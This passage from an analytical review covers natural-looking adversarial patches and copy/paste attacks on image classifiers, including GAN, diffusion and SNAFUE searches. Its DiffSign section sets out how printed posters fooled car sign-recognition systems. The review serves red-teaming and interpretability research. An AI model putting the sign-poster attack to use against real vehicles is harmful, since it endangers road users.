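The flowers cover 10% to 20% of the image. Doan and colleagues used only 100 images to search for them, then tested four on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The targets were custard apple, artichoke, pineapple and conch, and each flower made the classifier assign between 94.1% and 95.1% of the images to its target. The flower targeting conch succeeded at least 91.8% of the time at each of nine positions, so it did not depend on hiding the main object. Random flowers had no comparable effect. In a test on 1,000 images, 256 random flowers covering about a fifth of the image raised the rate of errors of any kind from 21.1% to an average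 of 30.5%.

People mostly accepted the flowers as natural. In a study with 250 participants, the flowers scored 90% for naturalness, compared with 12% for Brown and colleagues' patches. In a second study of the same size, the generated flowers scored 89.6%, compared with 97.2% for real flowers.

Patches that look like flowers work well only when they cover more than about 10% of the image. When Doan and colleagues let the generator's weights change during the search, the patches no longer had to look like flowers, and a patch covering only about 5% succeeded on nearly every image.

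These flowers also reveal less about the classifier than BigGAN patches do, because the attacker decided in advance that the patch would show a flower, while a BigGAN search can end at any of a thousand kinds of object. The choice of targets may also explain part of the result. Custard apples, artichokes and pineapples all have overlapping scales that look a little like petals, so the search may have found flowers that resemble them.

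*Seeing Isn't Believing* describes a conditional GAN that makes a patch for an input image and target class chosen by the attacker. The method computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class on a surrogate network, a ResNet-50 that the attacker controls, and places the patch at the heatmap's peak. The generator makes the patch by redrawing a real picture, called the seed patch. Its loss has three terms: the negative log-probability of the target class, the pixel difference from the seed, and the difference from the seed in VGG16's activations. The loss has no discriminator term, so the method is a GAN only in a loose sense.

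Patches of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, have a reported target rate above 99% on all six ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the rate falls from 99.3% at the heatmap's peak to 39.5% at the centre and 5.6% at a random position, whereas the conch flower worked almost equally well everywhere.

Three problems cast doubt on these numbers. The paper calls the attack black-box, but training follows the gradient of a loss that includes the attacked network's target probability. In one ablation, the generator learned only to copy the seed patch and had no information about the target, yet 15% to 18% of images were still reclassified as the target. Either the seed patches already resembled the target or the figures are wrong. The paper also defines target-class success in two ways, one of which is the share of patches that a classifier labels as the target when shown the patch alone. Casper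 and colleagues would count those patches as failed disguises.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced the first natural-looking patches made this way. When its search ignored the prompt, the patches stopped looking natural before they reached comparable strength, so a good generator does not guarantee a recognisable picture.

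Most patches made with diffusion models target object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. All the attacks that the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists under patches and physical attacks target detectors. Work on ImageNet classifiers has tended to alter the whole image. *NatADiff* (2025) generates complete adversarial images with Stable Diffusion. *Adv-TGD* (2026) edits an image's overall appearance towards a target class, but for this task it shows examples without a success rate.

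The strongest targeted result comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, makes a poster that a car's sign-recognition system classifies as a chosen road sign but most people don't recognize as that sign. The poster stands alone, so the attack doesn't have to overcome a source class, as it would when changing a whale into a shark.

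DiffSign searches over the diffusion model's starting noise and an embedding used alongside the prompt. One part of its loss penalises low confidence in the chosen sign. The other favours a picture that matches a description such as "with a ghost paint on it", as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. Without the first part, the success rate for stop signs fell from about 82% to 0.9%, so the prompt alone was not enough.

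Ma and colleagues printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector identified the target sign in 83.3% of frames overall, with a low of 47.8% for the stop sign at night. On two commercial car models, the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of test drives. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw the target sign in the pictures, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

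The diffusion model had little prior information about Chinese speed-limit signs, and the success rate for these signs was only 14.6% when the search started from noise. It rose to 82.5% when the team started from a picture of a genuine sign and changed features such as the number. An altered sign keeps some of the real one's appearance, so it is less surprising that a detector still recognises it.

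### Visible content or hidden detail

Patches from a generator often contain features that suggest why they work, but the network may be reacting to something else in the same pixels. The "barbershop" patches of Casper and colleagues contain the stripes of a barber's pole, and their patches for making a network classify a bee as a fly contain coloured balls. Casper and colleagues ask whether such patches work because of their interpretable qualities or because of "hidden motifs".

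A fine texture lowers the loss as much as a visible object does if it raises the target's probability equally, so a low loss does not show which of the two a patch relies on. The disguise terms even make hidden detail more likely, since they penalise visible resemblance to the target.

Fine detail can also be enough to make a classifier choose the target class. Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible patches, which were made without a generator, did this to ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images. When 28 people compared altered images with the originals, they picked out the altered one only 4.2% of the time. A patch made with a generator could contain similar fine detail beneath its coloured balls.

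Blur and noise during the search, and later printing, should destroy the most delicate signals. But a patch that still works after these steps does not necessarily fool the classifier through its visible content. For example, Dutta and Zhang report an average success rate of 70% for printed copies of their patches, even though people barely notice the patches on a screen.

How well a patch transfers to other networks also suggests how it works. A patch that relies on recognisable content should fool other networks too, because they learned from similar photographs, but one that exploits a detail peculiar to one network should not. DiffSign fits the first description, since its stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of digital tests on average across eight detectors. An earlier pixel-based attack reached 98.6% on its source model but no more than 20.4% on any other.

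*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) found the opposite with untargeted patches against systems that match photographs of the same person. Its natural-looking patch, made with a diffusion model, cut the matching score from 90% to 5% on the network used in the search, but only from 72% to 43% on another network. An unrestricted patch cut both scores to 0.4%, so the natural-looking patch depended more on the particular network. Ma and colleagues write that it remains poorly understood why DiffSign transfers so well.

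They also compared what people and detectors rely on, by removing features of a stop sign from the prompt:

| Removed from the prompt | People who saw a stop sign | Images in which the detector did |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

With all four features removed, the model still detected a stop sign in more than half of the images. *MAGIC* (2024) links the success of an earlier attack of this kind to "non-robust" features, which help a network predict the label but mean nothing to people. The table is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because each row covers only three attacks and some people still saw a stop sign in the last row, so visible traces probably remained.

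A more direct test is to replace the patch with an ordinary photograph of what it seems to show, such as a traffic light if the patch seems to show coloured lights. The photograph contains none of the patch's optimised detail, so if the classifier still labels the bee a fly, the visible content is a real cause of the error. If it doesn't, the patch may depend on hidden detail, or the person may have misread the patch. Casper and colleagues used these copy/paste attacks to check their own interpretations.

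## Copy/paste attacks designed by people who read the network

People can use copy/paste attacks to check what a synthetic patch seems to show, but they can also design them by studying the network. They look at pictures or descriptions of what the network's units respond to, find a feature that the network wrongly links to a class, and paste an ordinary object with that feature into an image. The baseball on the grey whale was found this way.

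### How to build an Activation Atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a map of the features that one layer of InceptionV1 responds to. Carter and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through the network. From each one, keep the activation vector at a single random position, away from the edges. At some layers the vector has 512 numbers.
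2. Lay out the million vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the vectors in each grid cell.
4. Turn each average into a small picture, or icon, by feature visualisation.
5. Work out which class each grid cell supports most, and label the icon with it.

Feature visualisation is a gradient search like the one for a patch, with a different score. It starts from an average vector v and changes the pixels of an image until the image's own activations h resemble v. Carter and colleagues maximise

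(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖·‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product of h and v, multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product alone can grow just because h gets longer, so the cosine puts more weight on h pointing in the same direction as v.

Step 5 relies on attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector contributes to each class's logit:

a_c(h) = h · ∇_h z_c

For example, a unit with an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 to a class if raising the activation by 1 would raise that class's logit by 0.5. The estimate is exact at the last convolutional layer, apart from the constant, because the logits are linear in the activations there, and it is approximate at earlier layers. An icon's label comes from the average attribution over all the vectors in its grid cell, which come from all kinds of photographs. The label therefore shows what a feature usually supports,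 which may differ from the feature's effect when it appears next to a whale.

A map of all 1,000 classes is too crowded for finding an attack. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues keep only the activation vectors that contribute strongly to them and plot the difference in attribution, a_t(h) − a_s(h), from left to right. The layout algorithm t-SNE groups similar vectors vertically. Icons at one edge show features that support the source class, those at the other edge show features that support the target, and those in the middle show features that the two classes share.

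At the last convolutional layer, this difference is the cell margin from the earlier formula, up to a constant and a division by the number of cells. A pixel search raises that margin as far as possible, whereas a person reading the plot looks for natural features that already have a high margin.

### A locomotive, a baseball and noodles

Carter and colleagues noticed icons that favoured the target class despite looking like something else. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one of the icons favouring "scuba diver" looked round, shiny and metallic, and had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They pasted a picture resembling this icon onto a photograph of a snorkeller, and the label changed to "scuba diver". Their explanation is that the network uses its locomotive features to recognise air tanks.

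In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a similarly odd feature on the shark side seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It also appeared among the "great white shark" features at the last convolutional layer, where it supported many ball classes, most of all "baseball". Pasting a small baseball onto the whale image changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

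A small example shows why the baseball's size matters. Suppose the logits are 10 for grey whale, 8 for great white shark and 0 for baseball, and that each step up in size adds 1 to the shark logit and 3 to the baseball logit. After three steps the shark leads with 11, against 10 for the whale and 9 for the baseball. After five steps the baseball leads with 15. The attack works only between two and four steps. If the shark logit had started at 5, no size would have worked, because the baseball would have overtaken the whale before the shark did. An object that mainly supports its own class can therefore push an image into a third class only if that class was already close behind, which is more likely when the original and target classes are similar, like whale and shark.

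The third comparison was between "frying pan" and "wok". The wok side contained noodle-like icons with a strong attribution to "carbonara", so Carter and colleagues added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan. The noodles lowered the network's confidence in "frying pan" less than the other patches had lowered its confidence in their photographs' original classes. A weaker effect could be expected from the plot, because the noodle icons lay nearer the middle.

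The baseball works because it shares a visual feature with a shark's mouth, though the two are unrelated. Noodles don't look like a wok, but Carter and colleagues suspect that they work because the training set contains more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* compares this second kind of error to problems of fairness and bias, where a model also relies on something that is correlated with the right answer but does not cause it.

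### Ten patches on 1,000 photographs

Carter and colleagues then tested whether the three published examples were typical. For each example, they assembled ten patches, including the published one, and pasted them onto 1,000 photographs of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target on about 2 in 5 images. When they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each patch, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. They used a noise patch as the control for each attack.

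Choosing the patch's corner and size raises the success rate surprisingly little. If the patch had an independent 40% chance of working in each of the four corners, at least one corner would work on 87% of the images. When the patch fails in one corner of a photograph, it must usually fail in the others too, perhaps because the network assigns very high confidence to the source class.

Success rates also vary widely between patches. OpenAI reports 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some of the patches that exploit a shared feature. A person reading the atlas can therefore find a patch that works nearly every time, but cannot count on finding one. The test photographs came from the training set, so the network had already learned their correct labels, and its classifications of new photographs might be easier to change.

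The atlas is a limited tool for finding attacks. It shows only features that occur in the sampled photographs, and a badly chosen grid can average an important feature away. It also doesn't show how features combine. No part of it contains a whale together with a baseball, so a person has to think of combining them.

### Logical descriptions of single neurons

Studying a large atlas takes time, and two people may notice different things in it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used short logical formulas instead of pictures to describe neurons. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole".

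Their method needs photographs in which people have marked every pixel with the concepts it belongs to. For each neuron, it marks the positions where the activation is among the top 0.5%, then searches for the formula that best matches the marked area. The formulas combine 1,105 concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

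The mean IoU was 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For comparison, two areas of 100 pixels that share 18 have an IoU of 18/182, or about 0.1. Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, and these neurons can help a person design an attack. Each neuron in this layer has a weight for every class, so a person can list the neurons that contribute most to a class and look for concepts unrelated to that class.

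One of the neurons that contributed most to the label "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron responded to vertical rails, which fire escapes and cradles both have. Pasting a cradle into a photograph of a street changed the label to "fire escape". Pasting washing machines into a photograph of a forest path changed the label to "viaduct".

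They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Objects that were too small didn't change the label. The igloo worked in most other settings, but the cradle was less reliable, and the washing machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead. These tests show how much each example depends on placement, but they don't measure the success rate over many photographs.

Three other networks trained on the same scenes, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, help to show whether an error comes from one network or from the training data. The igloo did not work across the networks, so Mu and Andreas attribute that error to the particular ResNet-18. However, a neuron for water that is not blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the label to "grotto" in many of the networks. They suggest that a bias in the shared training data caused this error. This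 change removes support for the source class instead of adding support for the target, so no one could have predicted "grotto" from the neuron's formula alone.

The formulas can only use concepts people have labeled in advance. They also describe neurons one at a time, so they miss any feature the network spreads over several neurons. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof of what causes a decision.

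### Captions for neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the fixed list of concepts. Their method, MILAN, writes a caption for each neuron in ordinary language. It collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most, marks the regions responsible, and chooses the caption d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ·log p(d)

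where E stands for the marked regions. The first term rewards captions that a person would be likely to give these regions. The second penalises captions that people would give to almost any neuron, and λ = 0.2 keeps the penalty small enough for the captions to remain readable. Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the captions with human descriptions using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's captions scored between 0.31 and 0.38. Single-concept labels scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas scored only 0.01 to 0.03, partly because that method produces long expressions from a smaller vocabulary. People's descriptions did not match each other closely either, scoring 0.17 to 0.27, so many neurons may have no single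 best description.

Some captions would mislead an attacker. MILAN described a neuron that responds to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and other objects as "noodle dishes", which suggests the wrong object to paste. It described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns", which doesn't suggest any object. MILAN also depends on its collection of human descriptions, and *CoSy* (2024), a later evaluation of such methods, notes that this limits its use on other tasks.

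Captions make it possible to search for odd neurons automatically. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the neurons of a ResNet-18 by how much the words in each neuron's caption differed in meaning. A neuron captioned "dog faces and cupcakes" ranks high. Another high-ranking neuron responded to animals and vehicles and had large weights for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers took three photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles and pasted in objects the neuron responds to. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the image as "amphibian", which they describe as completely unrelated to the pasted object.

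The label is closely related to it, since the full name of this ImageNet class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and salamanders have their own classes. The network had labelled one kind of military vehicle as another. The neuron may still mix animals with vehicles, since it also supports "hermit crab", but this example doesn't show that the mixture causes errors.

### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

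Formulas and captions reveal whatever odd links the neurons happen to have, so a person can't use them to start with a chosen source and target. In 2021, Casper and colleagues started with a chosen pair of classes and used their generator, without the disguise terms, to make synthetic patches for that pair. They then looked for motifs in the patches that resembled real objects. The coloured balls in the bee-to-fly patches reminded them of traffic lights. When they pasted a traffic light into one photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

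They found a similar attack in which pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant changes the classification to African elephant. They tried at most ten natural patches for each of these attacks. They then tested the chosen patch on 50 photographs of the source class and published the six on which confidence in the target class rose most.

Both choices may make the results look stronger than they are. Six is 12% of 50, so a patch that works on only about one photograph in eight could produce all six examples. With ten attempts, some success could also be due to luck. The examples show that these combinations can fool the network, but not how often.

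Casper and colleagues also asked whether feature visualisation would have suggested the same objects. For each class in their attacks, they synthesised class impressions, which are images that maximise the class's logit. They found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the "fly" images, and no more blue in the African elephant images than in the Indian elephant images.

This may be because a class impression shows what is typical of the target class in general. The synthetic patches came from a search over photographs of the source class, so they can show what makes the network classify a bee as a fly, even if the same feature would have no effect on another image. When the two classes are similar, their class impressions share most features and show little of what distinguishes them.

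This comparison is only suggestive. It covers four pairs of classes, with six images for each class. Casper and colleagues already knew which objects had worked when they looked for them in the class impressions. They did not have someone else choose ten objects from the class impressions and test those, so feature visualisation might have suggested other objects that work just as well. A class impression is also a weaker tool than the atlas, which draws on activations from real photographs and plots the difference between the two classes directly.

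### When a picture of two objects has a wrong label

Every copy/paste attack produces a picture of two things, but an ImageNet classifier gives only one label. For a whale with a baseball, "grey whale" and "baseball" are both defensible labels, but "great white shark" is wrong because there is no shark in the picture. An attack is therefore most convincing when the target is a third class that describes neither object. The igloo in the corridor also meets this standard, because its target class, "clean room", describes neither the igloo nor the corridor.

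The frying pan is harder to judge because many pans have a shape between a frying pan and a wok, and the contents are reasonable evidence of which one it is. A person who saw noodles in a pan might also say "wok". If the pan is clearly flat, the network's label is a mistake, but if the shape is unclear, the label is a reasonable guess that turned out wrong.

The bee with the traffic light lies somewhere in between. There is no fly in the picture, but a bee looks much more like a fly than a whale looks like a baseball, and the network was only 55% sure of "bee" to begin with. Casper and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting a bee into photographs of traffic lights, and the label again became "fly". They do not claim that these pictures are "necessarily adversarial". A small insect on a traffic light is hard to identify, and "fly" is a plausible answer. They include the reversed case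 because its synthetic patches looked different from those for bees, which shows that the search depends on the source images.

Researchers could settle many of these cases by showing the pasted pictures to people who don't know the target label and asking which labels fit. If some of them say the target label fits, the picture is ambiguous. The original photographs need the same check, because some may already be ambiguous.

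### Other reasons why a paste might work

Even when a pasted object causes a clear error, the person may have misread the network. Pasting a noise patch instead can rule out occlusion as the cause, but any real object of similar brightness and shape might have caused the same error. The igloo might work only because it is large and white, as many clean rooms are. A researcher could test this by pasting a white van or a white tent of the same size.

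The baseball raises a similar problem. The successful paste supports the claim that baseballs push whales towards "great white shark", but it doesn't show which part of the baseball is responsible. If the stitching is responsible because it resembles a shark's mouth, then pasting a baseball without stitching should fail, and pasting a white object with red stitching should succeed.

To test whether a particular neuron is responsible, a researcher can set its activation to zero and repeat the paste. If the label still changes, the neuron was not necessary. Hernandez and colleagues deleted neurons this way in a separate experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images, then tested it on images with random names in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. Using the captions,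 they identified 300 neurons that seemed to respond to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons chosen without the captions raised it by less than 1.

They used the misleading test images to decide how many units to delete, and the gain was 3.1 points when they chose the number without those images. The result is still good evidence that the captions picked out the right units, because both sides of the comparison used the same procedure and differed only in whether they used the captions.

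The copy/paste studies have no equivalent comparison. A fair comparison would give one group the atlas and another only the names of the two classes, let both choose the same number of objects, and test every object on new photographs. Someone without the atlas might well think of noodles for a wok, but probably not of a baseball for a shark. So the baseball would be better evidence for the value of looking inside the network even if the two patches had worked equally often.

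Carter and colleagues report that some pairs of classes reveal no such patches, that pasting in an object that matches an icon sometimes has no effect, and that they tested only one network. They also concede that optimised patches are far more reliable and that a different approach would probably be better for finding natural patches systematically. They credit the atlas with revealing these patches before anyone knew to look for them.

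A later paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), also describes the limits of searching by hand, calling the hand-designed attacks "simple proofs of concept". By then, Casper and colleagues had reproduced the successful attacks with an automated search.

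## Automating the search for natural patches

Casper and colleagues automated the search with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). The attacker first makes synthetic patches that cause the network to classify source-class images as the target class, then uses them as queries to search a large library of ordinary pictures for those that produce similar activations in the network. In the bee-to-fly attack, a person had to notice that coloured balls look like traffic lights. SNAFUE replaces that step by comparing embeddings, so a person only has to look at ten pictures at the end and work out what they have in common.

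### How SNAFUE works

The attack experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a library of 265,457 pictures. For one source class and one target class, the search runs as follows:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keep the 10 that fool the network best. Of the three disguise terms, the loss keeps only the one that penalises resemblance to the target.
2. Run the 10 patches and the whole library through the network, each picture on its own, and record the 512 activations of the penultimate layer.
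3. Weight the synthetic patches' activations, as explained below.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every library picture and every weighted patch, and score each picture by its highest similarity.
5. Discard the pictures for which the network ranks the target among its ten most likely labels, and keep the 300 best of the rest.
6. Paste each of the 300 into all 50 validation photographs of the source class, at random positions, and keep the 10 that raise the target's confidence most.

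The library pictures need no labels, so any collection will do. More than half of this one comes from ImageNet's validation set and from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Most of the rest shows the surfaces of materials or comes from Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled concepts. (The sizes that Casper and colleagues list for the separate collections add up to only 245,457, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

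*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* reports that the penultimate layer worked better than other embeddings. Based on the cell formula, this may be because the layer in a ResNet-18 is the average over all cells of the last grid, so a picture's embedding shows roughly what the picture would add to that average when pasted into a photograph. But cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so a picture with activations twice as large would push the margin twice as far towards the target and still get the same score. The screening in step 6 makes up for this by measuring each picture's effect directly.

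### The two weights

Let V_ij be the activation of unit j for synthetic patch i. Each unit gets a weight that depends on how consistently it responds to the ten patches:

w_j = max(0, 1 − s_j / μ_j)

Here μ_j is the unit's mean activation over the patches and s_j is the standard deviation. In practice, a tiny constant added to μ_j prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to all ten patches gets a weight of 1. A unit that responds equally strongly to five patches and not at all to the other five gets a weight of 0, because s_j is slightly larger than μ_j. The search therefore uses only features that most of the synthetic patches share.

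Each patch also gets a weight, based on its average effect δ_i on the target's confidence:

h_i = (δ_i − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

Casper and colleagues multiply V_ij by both weights, intending h_i to give successful patches more influence. But multiplying a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so its cosine similarity to any other vector stays the same. As the paper describes the method, h_i only removes the least successful patch, whose weight is 0.

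A small example with three units and three synthetic patches shows what the weights do:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Patch B | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Patch C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Unit 1 is perfectly consistent, so its weight is 1. Unit 2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives 0.5. Unit 3 also has a mean of 2, but its standard deviation is about 3.5, so its weight is 0. The patch weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. After weighting, patch A is (4, 1.5, 0), patch B is (2, 0.25, 0) and patch C is (0, 0, 0). Now compare three library pictures with the patches:

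| Picture | Activations | Highest similarity without weights | Highest similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 0, 1) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Y | (1, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Z | (3, 0, 6) | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Without the weights, picture Z ranks first because it nearly matches patch B, including the strong response in unit 3 that the other patches lack. With the weights, the order reverses and Z ranks last. This is because the weights apply only to the synthetic patches, so Z's activation in unit 3 still makes its vector longer and lowers the similarity.

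### What the search costs

The obvious alternative is to paste every library picture into every source photograph. With 50 photographs and one position in each, this takes about 13.3 million runs of the network per source class.

SNAFUE runs the library through the network once and reuses the embeddings for every attack. Training each synthetic patch takes 64 batches of 32 images with the patch pasted in, so 30 patches take about 61,000 runs of the network. Screening 300 pictures on 50 photographs each takes another 15,000. An attack therefore needs about 76,000 runs, less than 1% of the number needed for the exhaustive search.

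The saving shrinks when an attacker wants many targets, because each pasted image yields confidences for all 1,000 classes at once. An exhaustive search over every ImageNet source class would take about 13 billion runs and cover every possible target. SNAFUE needs about 380 million runs for five targets per source class, about 35 times fewer. SNAFUE's training runs are also slower, because they involve the generator and a gradient. An attacker could also speed up the exhaustive search, for example by trying each picture on three photographs first and dropping the weak ones. Casper and colleagues did not test an exhaustive search, so nobody knows how many good patches SNAFUE misses.

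*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tests a related method on networks with planted triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method computes a synthetic change to the image that makes the network output the target, then uses that change to decide where and at what size to paste each of 50 real accessories. An accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five results for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search over positions and sizes. With 101 unrelated objects added to the accessories, the figures were 68% and 38%.

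Both searches used the same objects, so the advantage probably came from better positions and sizes. This supports SNAFUE only indirectly, because SNAFUE uses the synthetic patches to choose objects, which it then pastes at random positions. Planted triggers also tend to have a much stronger effect than accidental ones.

### Nine known attacks and 5,000 new ones

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that people had designed by hand. The nine exclude the traffic light that became a "fly", which they did not count as a successful targeted attack. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* reports that SNAFUE found working natural patches in all nine cases. In most cases, the patches had features similar to those people had found, and some also had new ones.

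Finding a patch that works at least once is a weak test, especially for the three attacks by Hernandez and colleagues, which involve only one source photograph each. The agreement about the features is better evidence, although the team judged it by eye. Carter and colleagues had designed their attacks for InceptionV1, so finding similar features in a ResNet-18 suggests that some of these errors come from the training data rather than from one network.

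For a broader test, the team attacked all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each source class, they targeted the five other classes to which the network gave the highest average confidence on the source's validation photographs. These are the pairs the network already confuses most. The synthetic patches were generally very successful. Of the natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) worked on at least half of the source images. The best natural patch reached that level for 963 of the 5,000 source-target pairs (19.3%).

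The successes were concentrated in certain pairs. All 3,451 successful patches came from the 963 pairs, an average of 3.6 out of ten per pair. If every patch had the same independent 6.9% chance of success, about 2,550 pairs would have contained at least one success. Whether a copy/paste attack works therefore seems to depend mainly on the two classes, and less on which of the ten photographs the attacker uses. For about four in five pairs, SNAFUE found no picture that worked on half of the source images.

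These rates may be slightly too high, because the ten patches seem to have been selected and tested on the same 50 photographs. A patch with a true success rate of 45% would reach 50% on a set of that size more than a quarter of the time.

Many of the results are easy to describe. Patches showing cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons and photocopiers as printers, and patches showing young children make it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other sets of patches show that the network associates black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* attributes the envelope and tricycle errors to biases in the training data, and the last three associations to how the network represents features. The training data explanation is plausible, since children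 often ride tricycles, but nobody seems to have checked it by counting how often cats and children appear in the training photographs.

A description such as "cats turn envelopes into cartons" is also broader than what the experiment tested. As with the igloo, the effect may come from something else in the pictures, such as a cardboard-coloured background. Pasting a random selection of the library's other cat pictures into photographs of envelopes would test the description.

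### Why crops of the target did better

The crops from target-class photographs had a success rate of 10.4%, against 6.9% for SNAFUE, though Casper and colleagues don't say how many crops they screened. An attacker who only wants the wrong label therefore has little reason to use SNAFUE on these pairs. Cropping a photograph also requires no gradients or embeddings, and synthetic patches work better than either method.

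The control does not show whether the embeddings help find good patches, because SNAFUE's filter is meant to remove pictures like these crops. The crops could outperform even a search that always found the strongest pictures left after filtering. They are also less informative, because "carton" is a defensible label for an envelope with a carton pasted onto it, but not for one with a cat pasted onto it.

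Casper and colleagues do not report a control that puts random library pictures through the same filter and screening. This control would show what the embeddings add.

Another useful baseline would rank the library using the network's weights instead of synthetic patches. In the notation of the cell formula, each picture's score would be (w_t − w_s)·f, where f is the picture's embedding and the w vectors are the weights of the two classes. The attacker could score the whole library almost instantly because the embeddings already exist. If this baseline found equally good patches, SNAFUE would not need to generate synthetic patches, which is its most computationally intensive step.

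The filter has two weaknesses because it relies on the network under attack. It lets through pictures of the target that the network fails to recognise, and it discards some of the most interesting errors. For example, if the network ranks "carton" among its ten most likely labels for a photograph of a cat, SNAFUE drops the photograph even though it shows no carton. A second network, or a person looking at the final candidates, could better distinguish pictures of the target from the network's errors.

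### From clothing to traffic

Casper and colleagues tested unrelated classes with an example from road safety, in which a car's vision system fails to detect a pedestrian. The sources were ten kinds of clothing that often appear with people, such as jeans, sweatshirts and trench coats. The targets were ten traffic-related classes, such as streetcars, tow trucks and traffic lights.

The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Still, 54% of the natural patches fooled the network on at least one image, and these were spread across 87 of the 100 pairs.

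The cell formula may explain this. At this patch size, each cell inside the patch has to favour the target about 5.5 times as strongly as each cell outside it favours the source. An ordinary photograph can rarely do this unless the source class has only a narrow lead. Narrow leads are common in the 5,000 similar pairs, because the team selected them for this kind of confusion, but rare between jeans and tow trucks.

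If this explanation is right, the problem is with copy/paste attacks in general. But SNAFUE may also have missed pictures that would have worked, and Casper and colleagues leave both possibilities open. An exhaustive search could settle the question for this library. For the ten clothing classes, it would take about 133 million runs, about a third as many as the 5,000-pair experiment required, and it would cover all the traffic targets at once.

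The experiment also only loosely models a missed pedestrian. A detector can miss a person without outputting any particular wrong class, so an untargeted attack would be enough to cause an accident.

### How the search fails

Casper and colleagues describe five ways in which SNAFUE can fail, with examples but no estimate of how often each occurs.

The search can fail in three ways. First, the library may not contain the feature that would fool the network, and no ranking can fix that. A library made largely of ImageNet pictures is likely to have many such gaps. Second, the search can miss a feature that is in the library. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* reports that SNAFUE returned only two of four planted triggers, even though the pictures of all four had been added to the library. Third, the search may return pictures that simply resemble the target. In an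 attack from hippopotamus to Indian elephant, the patches showed African elephants, which had passed the filter.

The other two arise when a person tries to interpret the results. For damselfly to dragonfly, the ten pictures had too little in common to suggest an explanation. The pictures for redbone to vizsla, two breeds of brown dog, shared so many features that nobody could tell by looking which ones mattered. Several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass. Pasting in more pictures could help. For example, if pictures of grass without a dog still change the label, the dog is not needed.

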